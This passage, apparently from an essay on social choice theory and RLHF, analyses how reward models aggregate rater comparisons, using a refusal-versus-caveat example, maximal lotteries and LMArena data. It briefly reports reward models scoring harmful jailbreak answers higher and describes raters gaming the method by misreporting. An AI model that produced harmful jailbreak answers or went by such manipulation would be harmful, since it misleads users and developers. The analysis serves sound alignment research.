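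When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50 per cent. A lead of 0.2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 55 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. The company chooses the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. It then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

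With only two answers, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher score, as under simple majority rule. With three or more, each answer's single score has to reflect its results against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the scores then rank answers by the Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of beating another answer. Their theorem applies whenever something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects the choices. It assumes unlimited comparisons, equally many for each pair, and a separate score for every answer.

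Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, the average win rate that the scores predict for each answer equals its actual average win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so its predicted average, and therefore its actual average, is higher. They trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes standard RLHF as Borda-like, and adds that, like the Borda count, it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner.

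### A majority that prefers refusal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about something risky. The chatbot can refuse, answer with caveats or answer plainly. Fifty-five per cent of the raters rank refusing first, the caveated answer second and the plain answer third. The other 45 per cent rank the caveated answer first, the plain answer second and refusing third. The company collects the same number of comparisons for each pair of responses.

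| Answer | Against refusal | Against caveated | Against plain | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveated | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| Refusal | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| Plain | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

Only differences between scores matter, so the table sets refusal at 0. Refusal beats both other answers and is most raters' first choice, yet the caveated answer scores highest. The scores imply that 63 per cent of raters prefer the caveated answer to refusal, but only 45 per cent do. This happens because the caveated answer's score must also reflect that every rater prefers it to the plain answer. Without the plain answer, refusal scores 0.2 higher than the caveated answer.

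Eric Maskin's defence of the Borda count partly applies here. The 45 per cent put the plain answer between the other two, which may be evidence that they care more about the choice between those two. But in RLHF the model itself usually generates the answers. If the company draws both answers in each pair at random from the model's output, the caveated answer scores highest when plain answers make up more than a tenth of that output, and refusal scores highest when they make up less. How often a model writes plain answers is not evidence of how much raters care.

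Adding reworded copies of an answer can also change the result. Suppose the company adds eight paraphrases of the caveated answer, and raters like all nine versions equally. If every pair is compared equally often, each version now wins 54.5 per cent of the time on average, and refusal overtakes them with 55 per cent. Halpern and colleagues think near-copies of this kind are common in generated text. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, though someone still has to choose how to measure closeness.

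Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand the method can manipulate it. Refusal gets the highest score if more than 35 of every 100 raters, all from the group that favours refusal, pretend to prefer the plain answer to the caveated one.

Training the chatbot on the scores can then magnify a small lead. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. If all three answers were equally likely at first, a chatbot trained with β at 1 answers with caveats 55 per cent of the time and refuses 33 per cent of the time. With β at 5, those figures become 93 and 7 per cent, although most raters wanted it to refuse.

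### When the scores follow the majority

Many developers ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. Refusal then ranks first with two wins, the caveated answer second with one, and the plain answer last with none. But under this rule a 55–45 win counts as much as a unanimous one.

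Collecting just one rater's choice for each pair has a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities in this case and picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. An answer that wins every recorded comparison has a perfect win rate, so no other answer can outrank it. However, the "majority" for each pair is one person, who may not agree with most other raters.

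So the Borda theorem doesn't apply to every reward model. In the example, whether the chatbot learns to refuse depends on how the company cleans its data, a step outsiders rarely see.

### Comparisons and the people who make them

The fitting formula adds up comparisons without using the raters' names. This resembles anonymity, but May's condition is about people, and raters who judge more pairs have more influence on the total. Suppose ten raters compare refusals with caveated answers. Six prefer refusals and judge 50 pairs each, while four prefer caveated answers and judge 100 pairs each. Caveated answers win by 400 comparisons to 300, although most raters prefer refusals. If one rater from each side exchanged opinions but kept their workloads, the result would be a tie at 350 each.

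The outcome changes when raters exchange opinions, so the procedure is not anonymous among raters, even though it treats all comparisons alike. The company can correct this by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater made, which restores the six-to-four result. This requires the company to record which rater made each comparison.

Equal weights would still leave a minority outvoted. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. If the company pools everyone's choices, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which makes most users slightly better off but may deprive poorer students of their best chance of paying for college. Like May's ballots, the comparisons don't record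 how much the choice matters to each student. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from such data, however many comparisons it includes.

They also studied the effect of pooling comparisons made under different instructions, using an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons show which answer was more helpful and half show which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, requests designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

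| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, they estimated a range of scores for each answer and judged the answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that do badly by either standard. The improvement came from using the bottom of the range, because the same model preferred the harmful answer in 32.1 per cent of cases when they judged answers by their average scores. These results come from 2023 systems, but they show how a single score can hide a disagreement that the company created.

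Taking a majority vote on each comparison first may not help minorities either. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority-voted labels can under-represent some social groups. It also cites a more recent finding that the mix of raters and the developer's way of handling disagreement both affect how a trained model behaves.

### Testing reward models as voting rules

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. Developers already combine raters' judgments somehow, and the theory is useful in practice because it lets them compare methods before choosing one.

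Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied two tests in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. The first is unanimity, which is also one of Arrow's conditions. The second, *pairwise majority consistency*, requires that if the majorities on every pair form a consistent ranking, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it does. The refusal example fails the second test because the majorities rank refusal first and the scores don't. It passes unanimity because an answer that everyone prefers to another must have a higher average win rate.

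Real reward models can't learn a separate score for every answer, because they have to score new answers too. Ge and colleagues studied models that describe each answer by a list of features, multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They proved that the usual way of fitting the weights can violate even unanimity.

Their proof uses three quite different answers and a near-copy of each. One answer, c, scores 0. Its near-copy, c′, is lower by a tiny amount ε on one feature and higher by δε on another, where δ is small too. If the features have weights θ₁ and θ₂, then c′ leads c by

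ε(δθ₂ − θ₁).

Every rater prefers c′ to c, and some weights would score c′ higher. But c and c′ are so alike that this comparison hardly affects the fit. The comparisons between very different answers determine the weights, and they make θ₁ larger than δθ₂, so c′ scores below c. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to more complex reward models.

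*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes it as obvious that the final ranking should pass both tests. The case for unanimity is much stronger than the case for majority rule. A company might choose the Borda count over majority rule because it values compromise, but it has no similar reason to overrule everyone.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that passes both tests. From the answers that the reward model can put first without contradicting a unanimous preference, the rule picks the one that wins the most two-way majority votes. It then fills second place the same way, and so on. The researchers stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to train a better chatbot. Their proof shows that failures of unanimity can happen, but it does not show that they are common.

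### Majority cycles among answers

Scores always form a ranking, so no set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if majorities don't form a cycle, some set of scores matches them all.

In their simulations, about 6 per cent of the mixes of opinion about three answers contained a cycle. They also proved that, under a standard model of how rankings vary, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. For example, if three raters rank ten answers at random, about seven of the 120 possible sets of three answers form cycles on average.

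A cycle among bad answers does little harm if one good answer beats them all. Liu and colleagues show that the chance of such a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero, though slowly, as the list of answers grows. With three raters, making the list four times as long roughly halves the chance. Their model limits how much better one answer can be than the rest, so every added answer is a serious rival. That assumption may suit a request for a poem, but not a question with one correct answer.

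Most data from real raters concern whole models rather than answers to one request. Many of these data come from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in a selection from an early set of these votes, although the results did not fit a consistent order. This matches the evidence from elections, where a Condorcet winner usually exists even if opinion is not neatly ordered.

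Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million votes from the site to test whether one score per model predicts the results. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, perhaps because people comparing near-copies focus on the few differences. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so one score per model can rank models reasonably well even if it gets the odds wrong.

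Two other findings are easy to mistake for evidence about the public. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects in a knowledge test for AI models, but the "voters" were measures such as accuracy and speed. It counted a subject if any of 20 possible trios of measures produced a cycle, which makes cycles easier to find. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studied cycles in language models' own choices. It suggests that a model may switch between several consistent orderings, so its combined choices can form a cycle, as a group's can.

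### Lotteries over answers

If no answer beats all the others, a chatbot can vary its answers. A *maximal lottery* gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat the lottery on average. If p and q are two lotteries, and M(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a, then p is maximal if

Σ p(a) q(b) M(a, b) ≥ 0 for every q,

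where the sum covers every pair of answers a and b. In a cycle of three answers with equal majorities, each gets a probability of one third. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1.

*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a chatbot towards this kind of result. It replaces the scores with a model of how likely raters are to prefer one answer to another. The chatbot is then trained against versions of itself until no rival's answers would be preferred more than half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) connects the method to maximal lotteries.

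*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a version of Nash learning won 59.8 per cent of comparisons against RLHF in a test of summarising text. This is encouraging evidence of quality, but people may disagree much less about summaries than about when a chatbot should refuse a request.

A theoretical argument also favors maximal lotteries. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Gölz and colleagues on how much average satisfaction a method can lose in the worst case. Let η measure how consistently raters pick the answer they like better. When η is large, the best possible average can be at least about η times what RLHF achieves, but only about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves. No method can guarantee a better ratio than the maximal lottery's if each rater makes one comparison. The ratio grows with η because very consistent choices reveal less about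 how strongly people feel.

Maximal lotteries do not protect minorities the way lottery voting does. The table shows how often a chatbot would give each answer in the refusal example if it were fully trained with no penalty for changing its earlier behaviour.

| Method | Refuse | Answer with caveats | Answer plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted scores | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Majority vote on each pair, then fitted scores | 100% | 0% | 0% |
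| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lottery voting | 55% | 45% | 0% |

Under lottery voting, a rater cannot gain by misreporting, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of a method with this property. But *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that pairwise totals don't contain enough information to run it. Suppose half the raters rank refusal first, the caveated answer second and the plain answer third, and the rest rank them in the opposite order. Every pair splits 50–50. If the caveated answer and refusal swap places in every ranking, every pair still splits 50–50, but the caveated answer's chance of winning rises from zero to a half. A company that wanted to use lottery voting could ask raters to name their favourite from the whole list.

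A maximal lottery can also serve some groups badly. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to LMArena votes. It gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse among people who wrote in some languages. A *robust lottery*, which maximises the lowest win rate across language groups, divided the probability among four models and raised the lowest win rate. Like group-aware consensus, it gives small groups extra protection, and someone has to choose the groups.

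Often the group doesn't need a single answer. A chatbot could learn which users want caveats and which don't, so both the 55 per cent and the 45 per cent get what they prefer. Halpern and colleagues note the concern that personal versions may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also can't settle cases where an answer affects someone other than the user, such as a request for help with a dangerous weapon.

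### Whether raters are voters

None of these methods changes who rates the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) objects that pooled choices from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't amount to society's preferences, whatever rule combines them. The company hires the raters, picks the requests and often tells the raters what to look for. In the Anthropic dataset, raters who chose the more helpful answer were applying a standard they had been given, whether or not they agreed with it.

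This objection is decisive against anyone who presents RLHF as a public vote. It matters less if the company is asking something raters can judge, such as whether a summary is accurate. The company then has good reason to give the more accurate raters extra weight, as with the panel that judged whether a boiler was safe.

Many requests fall between these cases. When raters decide whether a chatbot should refuse, they may be following instructions, estimating a risk or expressing their own values, and the recorded choice doesn't show which. A company could ask raters for their reasons, or separate questions of fact from questions of value and put the questions of value to a more representative group. *Hidden Consensus* describes one wider panel, PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. PRISM found that people's preferences about AI answers are subjective and depend on context. A more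 representative group is therefore likely to disagree more, and the choice of rule will then affect more of the chatbot's answers.
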